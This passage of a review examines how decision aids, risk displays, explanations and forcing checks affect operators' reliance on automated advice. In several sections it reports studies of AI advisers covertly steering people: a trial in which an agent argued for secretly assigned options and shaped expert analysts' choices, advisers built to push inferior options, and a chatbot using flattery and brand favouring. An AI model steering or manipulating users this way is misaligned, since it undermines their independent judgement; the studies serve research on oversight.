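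Three pilots whom Layton and colleagues describe as representative planned differently with different versions of the tool. All faced a line of thunderstorms on a flight from Portland to Chicago. The pilot who could only sketch routes drew one to the north and one to the south, allowed for the storm drifting further south than forecast, and chose the northern route after comparing them. The pilot who could ask the computer for a route decided to go north before asking, then checked the computer's route against the weather. The pilot whose computer suggested a route automatically began by evaluating that route, which went north.

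In that case the northern route was a good one. Layton and colleagues designed the third case so that the computer, which treated the forecast as certain, would suggest a poor route. Pilots who knew how unreliable forecasts are had reason to reject it. The researchers wanted to see whether an early suggestion would lead pilots to frame the problem the way the computer did. They conclude that the system's design strongly influenced both how pilots explored options and how well they performed, and that the influence depended on the type of case. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, and experience had no apparent relationship with performance.

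A better planner would fail less often, but it would still sometimes fail. Smith, McCoy and colleagues argue in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that the model inside any such tool is likely to be incomplete for a complex real task. Giving advice only on request helps here because the pilot has to think about the problem, and about what to ask for, before seeing an answer. But a pilot who doesn't ask gets no help. In another of the cases, for example, a pilot sketching a route alone could easily overlook headwinds to the south and pick a slower route.

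People have trouble correcting a flawed plan even when they distrust it. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022) had 247 people check and correct delivery routes proposed by four software "bots", whose plans earned 100%, 80%, 60% and 40% of the possible revenue. Participants trusted the worst bot significantly less than the best one, but their final plans were still worse with any of the three imperfect bots than with the perfect one. Frame and colleagues suggest that participants had anchored on the bot's plan.

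That explanation is somewhat uncertain because nobody planned the routes without a bot. A perfect plan helps anyone who leaves it alone, so lower scores with the other bots don't show that those bots made performance worse. The overall scores suggest that participants' corrections achieved little. Participants averaged between 72.5% and 76.9% on the four maps, and someone who accepted every plan unchanged would have averaged 70%, assuming that the percentages are comparable and that each bot appeared equally often. The participants were members of the public working online. Professional dispatchers might correct plans better, although the participants who said they knew most about route planning did worse than the rest.

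### When a person and a machine disagree

Operators often get advice from colleagues as well as from a screen. In 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo plane were on course to collide. Their automated warning systems told one crew to descend and the other to climb, but a controller, apparently unaware of the first plane's path, had told the second crew to descend. The second crew obeyed the controller, and the planes collided.

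Pearson, Welk and colleagues open *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids* with this accident and report an experiment on such conflicts. They asked 126 students to pick the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. A map of past bomb attacks and enemy territory favoured one route, while an intelligence officer on video recommended another. The students then rated the risk, their workload and their trust in each source.

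Students who saw more risk in the task trusted the officer more, but trust in the map didn't vary with perceived risk. Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less. But the students didn't choose the officer's route significantly more often than the map's. An earlier experiment with the same task, by Lyons and Stokes, found that people relied more on the automated tool when the researchers raised the risk.

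Neither result is strong enough to base a design on. Lyons and Stokes had only 40 participants, and Pearson and colleagues question whether the human adviser in that study was consistent from one trial to the next. In their own experiment, each student made only one decision and they did not vary the danger, so students who were more worried may have been more impressed by the officer. The map also didn't state a recommendation, so students had to work it out from the routes shown. Pearson and colleagues showed some students the map first, some the officer first and some both at once. Comparing the three groups could have taught designers a lot about the order of advice, but they report no such comparison. For now, a buyer has no good reason to assume that operators facing a dangerous case will side with the machine or against it.

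### Anthropic's trial of an agent that took sides

The clearest evidence of how far a recommendation can steer experts comes from a trial published in October 2026 by Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts who specialized in inferring cause and effect from data to work with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code and discusses the work in conversation. The analysts had to estimate how much an advisory service had raised productivity on the farms of a fictional cooperative, then tell the cooperative's board whether to expand the service or end it.

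The board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4% but hadn't defined productivity, and each of the analysts' choices could move the estimate by several percentage points, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元 in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). Turner (2026) sets out the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
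| How to compare farms | Change over time, against farms that didn't enrol | Levels of productivity, adjusted for other differences |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | All members |
| How to weight them | Each farm equally | By production |
| What to recommend | Expand the service | End it |

A separate coin flip for each analyst and decision determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, not to alter the data, and to switch if the data clearly contradicted its position. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), no analyst suspected this.

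On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. This figure is far more informative than an ordinary agreement rate because a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and a coin flip matches an analyst's own preference only half the time. On average, 86% of analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it, and 14% chose it when the agent favoured the other. If nobody picked an option just to oppose the agent, the coin flip determined about 72 of every 100 decisions, and the analysts would have made the other 28 the same way whichever option the agent favoured.

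The agent's push on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). However, even an analyst who thought hard about the recommendation was often reasoning from an estimate that the agent had already shaped. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer.

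The agent did this largely by speaking first and arguing for one side. KIberblick reports that on 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and that it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose otherwise. On 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When the agent disagreed with analysts who had taken a position, 60% switched, 53 points more than when it agreed. By comparison, in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people adopted contradictory advice in at most a third of cases. An agent that can argue back may be more persuasive than a line of text, though analysts also had less reason to resist when both options were sound.

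When the analysts justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. News reports overstated these results by treating them as proof that the analysts didn't know they had been steered. People who explain a choice of method normally talk about the method, and few would name the colleague who suggested it. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts had been persuaded or just went along. Either way, an organization can't use a written justification to show that an operator reached a decision independently.

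The trial is a limited guide to risk displays. No option was wrong, so the analysts' agreement was not overreliance, and someone short of time could reasonably let the agent choose between two sound methods. The agent argued for an option in conversation, which most displays can't do, and it showed no risk rating. The trial used one task, with invented data, in a field new to the analysts. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started, but an effect of 72 points is too large for that to cast much doubt on the main result.

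Real systems favor some options over others rather than choosing at random. An agent with no assigned side picked the same five options in 91% of test runs. If many teams use it, their analyses will tend to agree, and a reader may mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

Working with the agent also appeared to have large benefits. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of the analyses done without it (about 6 of 11) and 6% of those done with it (about 3 of 50). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. However, the 11 recruits who worked without AI had chosen to do so, so the two groups may have differed in skill or effort from the start.

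Other research suggests that the quality of the work depends on how people use an agent. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals think aloud as they took the same data-science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the output, so they finished less.

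A recommendation can also draw people towards a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted an AI adviser about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Each decision had one best option and three inferior ones. Advisers secretly designed to promote an inferior option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Between 76 and 87% of people still called those advisers helpful. The participants were members of the public and the advisers were built to mislead, so the numbers don't transfer to a dispatcher using an honest planner, but they do show that users can be satisfied with an adviser that gives bad recommendations.

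### When to show alternatives without being asked

A display should show alternatives when the operator might realistically prefer one. The recommended option may have a poor rating, which leaves room for improvement. The second-best option may be nearly as good, so that a small error would reverse the ranking. Or the operator may know or care about something that the system doesn't take into account, such as a sick passenger. The system can detect the first two cases from its own figures.

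If the planner gives two airports nearly equal landing odds, such as 55% for Cheyenne and 53% for Pueblo, the difference hardly matters, and the choice should depend on hospitals, mechanics or distance. The dispatcher should weigh those factors, just as the analysts in Anthropic's trial were supposed to decide what productivity meant. Recommending Cheyenne would make those judgements for the dispatcher by default. The display could instead show both airports as equally good on landing odds, list their other differences in a table, and recommend neither.

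A system that can give arguments as well as rankings should also give the best case for the runner-up. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest either this or having the agent ask for the user's view before giving its own, but they tested neither. A later section covers asking operators to decide first.

Alternatives take time to read, but a short list should take much less than the 37 seconds that the full display added to each change of plan in NASA's flight-following study. Both displays in that study ranked several airports, so the extra time came from the weights, factors and checklist. Suppose a dispatcher needs 10 seconds to read two more rows that are already on the screen, and 30 seconds to call them up through menus and read them. Always showing the rows then saves time overall if the dispatcher would otherwise have called them up in more than a third of cases. The NASA pilots explored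 alternatives for about 77% of high-risk aircraft and 38% of low-risk ones. At those rates, always showing the rows would save about 22 minutes per hundred high-risk aircraft but only about 2 minutes per hundred low-risk ones. If calling them up and reading them took 15 seconds instead of 30, always showing them would waste time on the low-risk aircraft.

The calculation assumes that the rows contain the information the pilot would have asked for. It also leaves out operators who would never have asked but notice a better option, and operators who abandon a good recommendation for a worse one, as some pilots did when they favoured long runways over better weather. Showing alternatives for poor ratings and near-ties, and keeping them one click away otherwise, is a reasonable starting point for most displays. An exception is a decision the operator must make within seconds, such as how to respond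 to ice on the wings, because there may not be time to read a second option.

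## Adding reasons and explanations to a rating

An explanation helps an operator catch wrong advice when it makes the mistake easier to find than it would be from the underlying data alone. Most explanations researchers have tested don't do this. Compared with people who get no explanation, people who get one of these usually accept correct advice more often, without taking longer, but they follow wrong advice about as often.

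### Two accounts of how explanations work

Suppose the planner's panel adds a line under "Divert to Cheyenne" that reads "Storm 40 miles west, crosswind within limits". On one account, a line like this makes the planner's advice easier to check, so operators check it more often and find more errors. For example, a dispatcher who has just heard that the storm is over the airport can see, without opening the report, that the planner is using old weather data.

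On the opposite account, the dispatcher hardly examines the line. Giving reasons makes a system look competent, so people agree with it more readily whether its advice is right or wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reviews research consistent with this. In tasks that people and an AI system did about equally well, explanations seemed to make people follow more of the system's predictions, both correct and incorrect, even when humans had written the explanations. The used-car experiment of 2026 showed a similar pattern.

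If explanations expose errors, people should reject more wrong advice, but if explanations make the system seem competent, people should reject less. Both accounts predict that people will accept more right advice, so that result can't show which account is correct. NASA's test of reason statements can't either, because the planner was never wrong by its own standard. Trust ratings don't distinguish the accounts, since people may trust a system more because they have checked it or because it sounds convincing.

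### The three-level model of transparency

Many designers plan explanations with a model that Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. It divides what a display can show into three levels.

| Level | What the display reveals | On the dispatcher's panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the system is doing and aiming for | "Divert to Cheyenne for the best chance of landing" |
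| 2 | Why | "Crosswind 18 knots, cloud base 600 feet" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | "55% chance of landing at the first attempt; wind uncertain after 18:00" |

Experimenters usually add the levels in order, so a level 3 display also shows the goals and the reasons. NASA instead added the chance of landing, which is a prediction, to its windows before adding the reasons for it.

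The model sorts information by subject, not by whether an operator can check it. "Crosswind within limits" and "crosswind 18 knots at 17:20" both belong to level 2, but only the second gives the dispatcher a figure and a time to compare with the latest weather report. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise a display as having all three levels even if it doesn't help operators find mistakes.

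### The vehicle experiments

Shayne Loft's group at the University of Western Australia has tested the model repeatedly with one task, in which people choose the better of two unmanned vehicles for a mission. The vehicles differ in how soon they would arrive, how much fuel they would use and how easily others could detect them. The weights given to these qualities vary by mission, and hazards on a vehicle's route, such as thunderstorms, change its scores. An aid calculates the scores and recommends a vehicle, but it sometimes leaves out a hazard or adds the wrong amount for one.

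Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people 120 missions each. All participants saw a bar chart of the aid's final scores for the two vehicles. Half also saw the calculation, with a symbol for each hazard the aid counted and the amount it added or subtracted. The aid was accurate on 90% of missions for some participants and 65% for others. Participants did not know the exact figure, but the instructions described the aid as either "highly reliable" or "only reasonably reliable".

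| | Final scores only | Scores and calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Handled right advice correctly | 88% | 94% |
| Rejected wrong advice from the 90% aid | 67% | 65% |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Workload, out of 100 | 57.6 | 53.0 |

People who saw the aid's calculation did better when its advice was right, were faster and found the work easier. But they didn't reject more of the wrong advice or trust the aid more.

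Gegoff and colleagues hoped that showing the calculation would correct two errors. People tend to reject good advice from an aid that is often wrong (disuse) and to accept bad advice from one that is nearly always right (misuse). Showing the calculation offset disuse. Among people who saw only the final scores, those with the less reliable aid accepted less of the correct advice, but reliability made no significant difference among those who saw the calculation. Misuse remained, as people who saw the calculation rejected 76% of the wrong advice from the less reliable aid but only 65% from the more reliable one.

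For the disuse result, people were counted as handling correct advice properly only if they chose the recommended vehicle and also said correctly whether the aid's information was accurate. Someone who accepted the advice but wrongly suspected an error in the chart was counted as having failed. The calculation makes errors in the chart much easier to judge, so part of the gain may have come from better judgements about the chart rather than greater willingness to accept good advice.

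The evidence on misuse is weaker. In the main tests, neither reliability nor the display had a significant effect on how often people rejected wrong advice, and the two did not interact significantly. The 11-point gap was significant only in a planned comparison, where the reported p = 0.02 matches a one-sided test and a two-sided test would give about 0.04. With the more reliable aid, people rejected about the same share of wrong advice with either display. The calculation therefore didn't prevent misuse, but there is no good evidence that it caused any.

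Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of the group's experiments and found the same pattern. When the aid gave more detail, people accepted correct advice more often, decided faster, reported a lower workload and trusted the aid more. They were no better at rejecting wrong advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the aid.

If the extra detail had only made the system seem competent, however, operators should have rejected wrong advice less often. Suppose operators accept 88% of right advice and reject 70% of wrong advice. If a new display just makes them more willing to agree, and they now accept 92% of right advice, a standard signal-detection model predicts that they will reject about 62% of wrong advice. If they still reject 70%, they have become better at telling right advice from wrong, even though their decisions improve only when the system is right. The pooled experiments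 found an improvement of this kind.

Results varied between experiments. In one of the two new ones, people accepted 92% of correct advice with the extra detail and 88% without it, but they were no better at telling correct advice from incorrect. This would be expected if people took the detail as a sign that the system was competent. Tatasciore and colleagues suspect that switching between the two displays between missions kept people from learning to use the detail.

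The task itself suggests why right advice benefits more. When the aid is right, people can quickly confirm that every hazard on the route has a symbol in the chart. When the aid has left a hazard out, they have to notice that a symbol is missing, which is probably harder. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* points to differences between people as well. In that 2025 study, extra detail made people with strong attention control more accurate but didn't help people with weaker control. (Attention control is the ability to stay focused on relevant information and ignore the rest.)

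A buyer may find the gain in speed and accuracy worthwhile. If an aid is right 80% of the time, operators who accept four percentage points more of its correct advice make 32 more correct decisions per thousand. But these results don't support a safety case that depends on operators catching the system's errors.

### Leaving the detail for operators to request

In their two new experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether people would study an explanation more carefully if they had asked for it. Letting people choose the level of detail for each mission did not make them more accurate than a fixed display did.

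People chose the fuller display on 41% of missions, and the stakes made no significant difference. Individuals varied widely. Of the 161 participants, 33 never chose the fuller display and 16 always did. In the second experiment, opening it took one click and no waiting, yet almost a quarter of the participants never did so.

If operators need part of an explanation to catch an error, the designer shouldn't put that part behind a button and count it as a safeguard. A button suits background detail that operators don't need in most cases.

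### Reasons that take too much work to check

People may read an explanation and still do nothing differently. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, had 126 people steer a ship among six others on a screen and work out which one was following them and whether it was hunting or shadowing. All the ships made some random moves, so participants had to watch how each one responded over many turns.

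After five moves, an aid highlighted the most suspicious ship and updated its choice after every further move. Half the participants also saw a reason, such as that Ship 2 had been "shadowing your ship for 13 out of the last 15 moves". The aid was right 87% of the time. Participants were right about 50% of the time without it and 75% with it, so they would have done better by always following it.

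Reasons raised trust from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale, but they didn't make participants more accurate or change how long they watched before deciding. When the aid was wrong, participants agreed with it 74% of the time with reasons and 68% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants apparently read the reasons, because they paused for 2.3 seconds when the first one appeared, compared with 1.7 seconds on the move before.

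The finding on wrong advice is imprecise because the aid was wrong on only about two of each person's 16 aided trials. The experiment could easily have missed a real increase in overreliance, but the results show no sign that reasons helped people reject wrong advice.

To verify the sentence about Ship 2, a participant would have had to remember 15 of its moves while watching five other ships. Patton and colleagues suggest that the task left people too little working memory to use the reasons. They also suggest that once the aid had pointed out a ship, people didn't need to be told what it was doing. Participants who chose the right ship named its behaviour correctly about 93% of the time, whether or not the aid gave reasons.

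The sentence also left out the most useful comparison, between the counts for the two ships. If Ship 4 had matched a hunting pattern on 12 of the last 15 moves, the choice between the ships would have been close, and the participant should have kept watching. A display with both counts would have let the participant see this at a glance, but the experiment didn't include one.

To test whether explanations also teach operators to do the job themselves, as designers sometimes hope, Patton and colleagues removed the aid for the last two trials. Participants did worse than they had before using it. Those who had seen reasons were right 50% of the time and the others 39%, but this difference could be due to chance.

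### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that whether an explanation reduces overreliance depends on how much effort it saves. In the earlier experiments they review, people answered questions about a passage or estimated the calories in a photographed meal. Checking the AI system's explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so having an explanation gave people little reason to check more.

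The rule for when to verify leads to the same conclusion. In the earlier example, opening the weather data caused 5 units of harm and was worthwhile if more than 6.25% of recommendations were wrong. If an explanation revealed the same mistakes with only 1 unit of harm, checking would be worthwhile above an error rate of 1.25%. If the dispatcher had to read the explanation and still open the weather data, the harm from checking would rise to 6 units and the break-even error rate to 7.5%.

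Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes that had four possible exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the system's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the highlighted route followed wrong suggestions less often. In small mazes the route made no difference, as the researchers had predicted, because people could easily solve them on their own. The researchers had expected a benefit in medium-sized mazes but did not find one. Routes written out as directions ("left, up, right") didn't reduce overreliance in mazes of any size, since following them square by square was hard work.

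People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus for each correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. In a final experiment, participants valued explanations more when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to understand.

Nobody accepted a wrong suggestion when using the version of the display that turned the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. But only 15 people used this version, and each saw about three wrong suggestions, so the true rate of overreliance could plausibly be as high as about 7%.

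Designers of risk displays will find these results hard to reproduce. The software can colour the route blue only if it detects that the route goes through a wall, and software that detected this would not have suggested that exit. The experiment shows that people reject errors they can plainly see, but not how to make a real system's errors visible.

A highlighted route through a maze is also an unusually complete explanation, because if it reaches an exit without crossing a wall, that exit must be right. The reasons given for a risk rating rarely prove that the rating is correct. "Strong crosswind" would support a 55% chance of landing about as well as a 45% chance, so a dispatcher can't use it to tell which figure is right.

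Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately removed features that might raise trust. They gave the system no name or personality and didn't tell people how accurate it was. This makes their experiments a weaker test of the idea that people treat an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. Even so, the written directions, which were hard to check, didn't increase overreliance, so an explanation doesn't automatically make people more willing to agree with the system.

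### Evidence from experts

Most of these participants were students or people recruited online. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* notes that in studies of experts, including work on nuclear plant control and ship navigation, the experts generally performed better with more transparent automation. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes faster responses to system upsets with displays designed for transparency. It also covers experiments in which people accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones, so the pattern from Loft's group doesn't always hold.

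Transparency can mean something different in a control room. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), which used a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant, defines it as making the automation's responsibilities, activities and effects directly visible on the operator's displays. An operator who can see what a controller is doing to a valve can compare that with the plant's other instruments. A paragraph of reasons for a recommendation gives the operator much less to compare with those instruments. This may be one reason the results from control rooms look better, although the operators' expertise could also explain it.

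In medicine, explanations often highlight the areas of an image that most influenced the system. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review published in 2026, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI system's prediction and 88.5% with highlighting added. The gain from highlighting was not statistically significant and amounts to about seven more correct answers in 875 readings. Highlighting shows which part of the scan the system used, but not whether it interpreted that part correctly.

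The same review rated only eight studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. In the most rigorous of these, researchers randomly assigned 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to differ for the system to give another answer, scored highest for understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants weren't medical experts, and the ratings don't show whether people would catch a wrong diagnosis.

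Experts who miss an AI system's error can perform worse than they would alone. *An Exploratory Study*, a paper on AI and urology images, cites a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians became significantly less accurate when the AI system was deliberately biased, for example against elderly or obese patients.

*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, May 2026) tested an explanation designed specifically for checking. In the experiment, 56 people with clinical training judged whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI system's advice was wrong on 6 of the 24 X-rays. Half the participants could open a card that named the area to check and the signs to look for there. The card gave no diagnosis, confidence score or highlighting.

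When the advice was wrong, participants with the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray more often and spent longer on the X-ray. The card didn't simply make them accept more advice. We would expect this if an explanation helps people check advice, but people can look at evidence without understanding it. In the life-support experiment, 11 of the students who accepted a false diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it. All the wrong advice in Han and colleagues' experiment concerned the same six X-rays, so the effect might differ with other images.

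### Can the operator see that the advice is wrong?

A designer can judge an explanation by taking a case where the system was wrong and asking whether an operator could tell from the explanation alone. If the explanation looks the same as it would for correct advice, operators can't use it to spot the error, though it may still persuade them to follow the advice.

Suppose only arrival time matters when choosing a vehicle for a mission. Vehicle 1 would take 30 minutes in clear weather and Vehicle 2 would take 38, but a thunderstorm on Vehicle 1's route adds 14 minutes. Vehicle 2 is the better choice, at 38 minutes against 44. The aid recommends Vehicle 1 because it doesn't account for the storm.

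| Explanation | What the operator sees | How to find the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | "Vehicle 1 will arrive sooner" | Work out both arrival times from the map |
| Bars with final scores | 30 and 38 minutes | Find the storm on the map and work out whether the 30 includes it |
| Bars with the calculation | 30 and 38 minutes, with no storm symbol | Find the storm on the map and notice that the chart has no symbol for it |
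| List of hazards | "Storm on route 1: +14 minutes, NOT COUNTED" | Read the line |

Only the list passes the test. The chart with the calculation looks the same as it would on a clear day, so operators have to compare it with the map to notice the missing storm. This takes much less effort than redoing the sum, but they have to think of it. If the aid had counted the storm but added 4 minutes instead of 14, the chart would show a storm symbol with the wrong number beside it. An operator who checked only that every hazard had a symbol would miss the mistake.

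To produce the list, the software needs a record of hazards separate from the faulty calculation. It could take the hazards directly from the weather feed and mark any that the aid hasn't used. But software that can do this can also correct the calculation or withhold the recommendation, which is safer than relying on an operator to read a line of text.

The operator is still needed to catch errors that no data feed would reveal. NASA's early planner had no information about the sick passenger, so no explanation of its calculations could have shown that something was missing. An explanation such as "crosswind within limits" would only have made Cheyenne look like a better choice. A short list of what the system leaves out could help. For example, "Does not consider medical needs or repair facilities" would give a dispatcher with a sick passenger a reason to look beyond Cheyenne.

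## Making checks easier, required or independent

Designers can make the underlying data easier to reach, have operators give their own answer before they see the system's, delay the advice, or require a reason for accepting it. In experiments, making a check easier has worked somewhat more reliably than requiring it. Required checks catch some mistakes, but they take time even when the advice is right, and people who face the same check every day give it less attention.

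### Where forced checks come from

Hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a doctor who is settling on a diagnosis too quickly. Researchers call these *cognitive forcing functions*, meaning steps at the moment of decision that push someone from quick judgement into analysis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. They argued that an explanation helps only people who examine it, and that most people instead form a general opinion of the system and follow its advice on that basis.

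In one experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click a button to see it.

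| Picked the right ingredient to remove | No advice | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the system got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

With the forcing designs, people followed wrong advice 48% of the time instead of 64%, but they still did far worse on those meals than people who had no advice. Overall accuracy barely changed, so people must have done worse when the advice was right. The averages imply that their accuracy on those meals fell from about 72% to 67%.

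Those gains and losses balanced because a quarter of the advice was wrong. If a system were wrong only 5% of the time, the same changes would lower overall accuracy by almost 4 points. Forcing would then be worthwhile only if following wrong advice did at least five times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer one. It also supports two often-repeated claims less strongly than its abstract suggests. The first is that people dislike the designs that help them most. This rests mainly on a correlation between people's ratings and their performance. People found the forcing designs more complex, but they liked and trusted them only slightly less, and neither difference was significant. The second is that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy thinking hard. This held for choosing both the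 ingredient and its best replacement, but for choosing the ingredient alone, people who enjoy thinking hard and those who don't improved by similar amounts.

### Judging first

An operator who chooses an answer before seeing the system's advice can compare the two instead of starting from the system's proposal. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether deciding first protects patients when a system that used to work starts to fail.

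Researchers asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. They told the participants that the system had been 96% accurate in tests, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the next ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the system's classification before they heard each recording. The other half gave their own answer first, then saw the system's and could change theirs.

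Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and judging first made no overall difference. In the last block, people who judged first were less accurate (52% against 65%), but an ordinary test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.09, so it is safer to conclude that judging first didn't help than that it did harm.

The initial answers of the physicians who judged first were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so these physicians often had the right answer and then gave it up. Their confidence in those answers also fell, sooner than their trust in the system did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians, having heard about the 96%, doubted themselves instead of the software. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable.

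A real failure might look different from this one, which developed over 40 cases. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from another recording. The physicians had no patient to examine and no other duties.

Forcing helped with meals but not with heart sounds, perhaps because disagreements about meals were easier to settle. Someone who has noticed the pasta in a photograph can see that the system missed it, but a physician who thinks there is a faint murmur can only replay the same recording, and the system supposedly has an excellent record. If this is right, a display that asks for a first answer should also respond to a disagreement, for example by bringing up another recording or sending the case to a colleague.

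Judging first also lets the organization monitor the system. Suppose physicians working alone are right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the system's. They will disagree with the system in 30% of cases if it is right 90% of the time, and in 45% if it is right 60% of the time. One physician with ten cases couldn't notice that difference, but a hospital that pooled 200 initial judgments could.

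The hospital would need first answers for only a sample of cases. This limits the extra work, because an operator who judges first does the whole job unaided and then reads the advice as well. Over time, operators might also start entering careless first answers to get to the advice. The heart-sound trial showed no sign of that, but it lasted only 40 cases.

A change of wording may sometimes protect the operator's own judgement without taking extra time. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose between medical and police help for someone in a mental health crisis. Without advice, their choices were unbiased. When a biased system recommended what to do, they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the system gave only a descriptive flag, with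 no recommendation, their choices stayed unbiased. By contrast, in an experiment on similar emergencies by Vejandla and colleagues, which *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites, cognitive forcing did not reduce the effect of biased advice.

### Delays and written reasons

If a delay works, it does so by giving people time to form their own idea of the answer. A 30-second delay on each of 60 cases takes half an hour out of a shift. Buçinca and colleagues' participants finished the whole study in 15 minutes on average, which is too short to show whether people keep thinking during the wait or learn to look at something else.

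Requiring people to give a reason for accepting advice should make them examine it first, but the evidence for this is weaker than citations suggest. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) credits earlier research with showing that people rely less on wrong advice when they must consider why it might be wrong. That research appears to be Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, but none of its three designs asked participants to do this.

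*AI Watchdog* reports a more direct test, in which 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics such as flattery and favouring a brand. Without protection, people followed the chatbot's steering in 71.7% of their decisions. A warning that appeared at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, their compliance with the chatbot was not distinguishable from that of people with no protection.

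Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment may have missed a modest benefit from the reply. The reply might also have distracted people from the chatbot's message or led them to talk themselves into the choice, though the researchers tested neither idea. Writing a reason doesn't guarantee independent thought, since the analysts in Anthropic's trial often justified their choices with the agent's own arguments. On a busy ward, staff who must fill in a text box will probably type phrases such as "agree with system", which still takes time.

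### Warning operators whose trust seems misplaced

A system could monitor for signs that an operator trusts it too much or too little and intervene only then, instead of forcing a check on everyone. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* notes that very few studies had tried this. Most had displayed information about the system continuously in the hope that people would adjust their trust.

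*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested such a warning in the task with uninhabited vehicles that Loft's group often uses. When a participant's trust was inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not improve accuracy. Showing more of how the aid had reached its advice improved accuracy and made decisions faster.

The message gave people a reason to check more carefully but didn't show them where to look. In terms of the rule for when a check is worthwhile, it increased the effort without making the check more likely to catch a mistake. *AI Watchdog* found something similar with briefings: people who learned about manipulative tactics beforehand flagged more of them, but the researchers could not establish that they resisted the tactics any better.

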